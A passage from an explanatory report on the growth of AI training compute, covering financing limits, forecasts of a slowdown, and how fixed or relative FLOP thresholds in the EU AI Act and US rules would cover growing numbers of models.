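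The cloud companies cannot pay for that from their earnings for much longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors. But Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

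Growth becomes harder to sustain once the leading developers have taken most of the world's chips. To keep growing 4-fold a year after that, they would need the whole industry to grow as fast. Even with chips improving at the current rate, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

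### Forecasts of a slowdown

People have predicted before that growth in compute would soon slow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that developers would have to move away from using ever more compute. The record for training compute has risen more than a hundredfold since then.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. If it doesn't, the post predicts that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. That date is reasonable if spending stops growing. With only the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, a hundredfold increase would take 11.5 years and a thousandfold increase 17 years, so a thousandfold increase starting in 2029 would be complete in 2046.

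Epoch AI's published views differ. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which came out in September 2025, the same month as Epoch AI's article on lead times, concluded that scaling was likely to continue until 2030. The full report lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Its conclusion is easier to reconcile with the article on lead times than it seems, because that article is about a company's total compute. The article accepted that training runs could keep growing 5-fold a year for another one to two years if developers gave them a larger share of that compute.

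The evidence on construction and chips suggests that a hundredfold increase is likely by about 2030. A thousandfold increase by then would require a single training run to use a much larger share of the world's chips, and spending to keep growing at least as fast as it is today for several more years.

### Laws that set a compute threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 32 times GPT-3's compute. Near the end of its term, the Biden administration set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules on access to American AI technology.

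A fixed compute threshold applies to more models each year. Most models take far less compute than the largest, so a threshold set near the record applies to very few at first. As all developers scale up, the threshold falls into the range where most of them work. GPT-4 took twice the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 94 times the threshold. If the record grows 5-fold a year, it increases tenfold relative to any fixed threshold every 17 months. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $10 million.

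In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited estimates of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 above the lower line. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. For the higher line, there are two sets of forecasts, the other from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025):

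| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 (Epoch AI) | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| End of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| 2030 (Epoch AI) | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's low and high figures come from scenarios in which the largest training cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion and $1 trillion, respectively. Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90% interval. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. Epoch AI also counts a base model and all the versions developed from it as one model, as with DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1. A regulator who counted each version separately would find more models.

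The number for 2027 may be closer to the low scenario. Only a few models, including Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, have central estimates of training compute clearly above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than that.

A fixed compute threshold can therefore also cover too few models, since a rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some of the most capable models of 2026. Lowering the threshold to include them would also include many weaker models.

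Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. But regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which developers now rarely publish. If GPT-6 Astra is taken as the largest, the threshold would be 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a threefold error in the estimate of its training compute could put the threshold anywhere from 3 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
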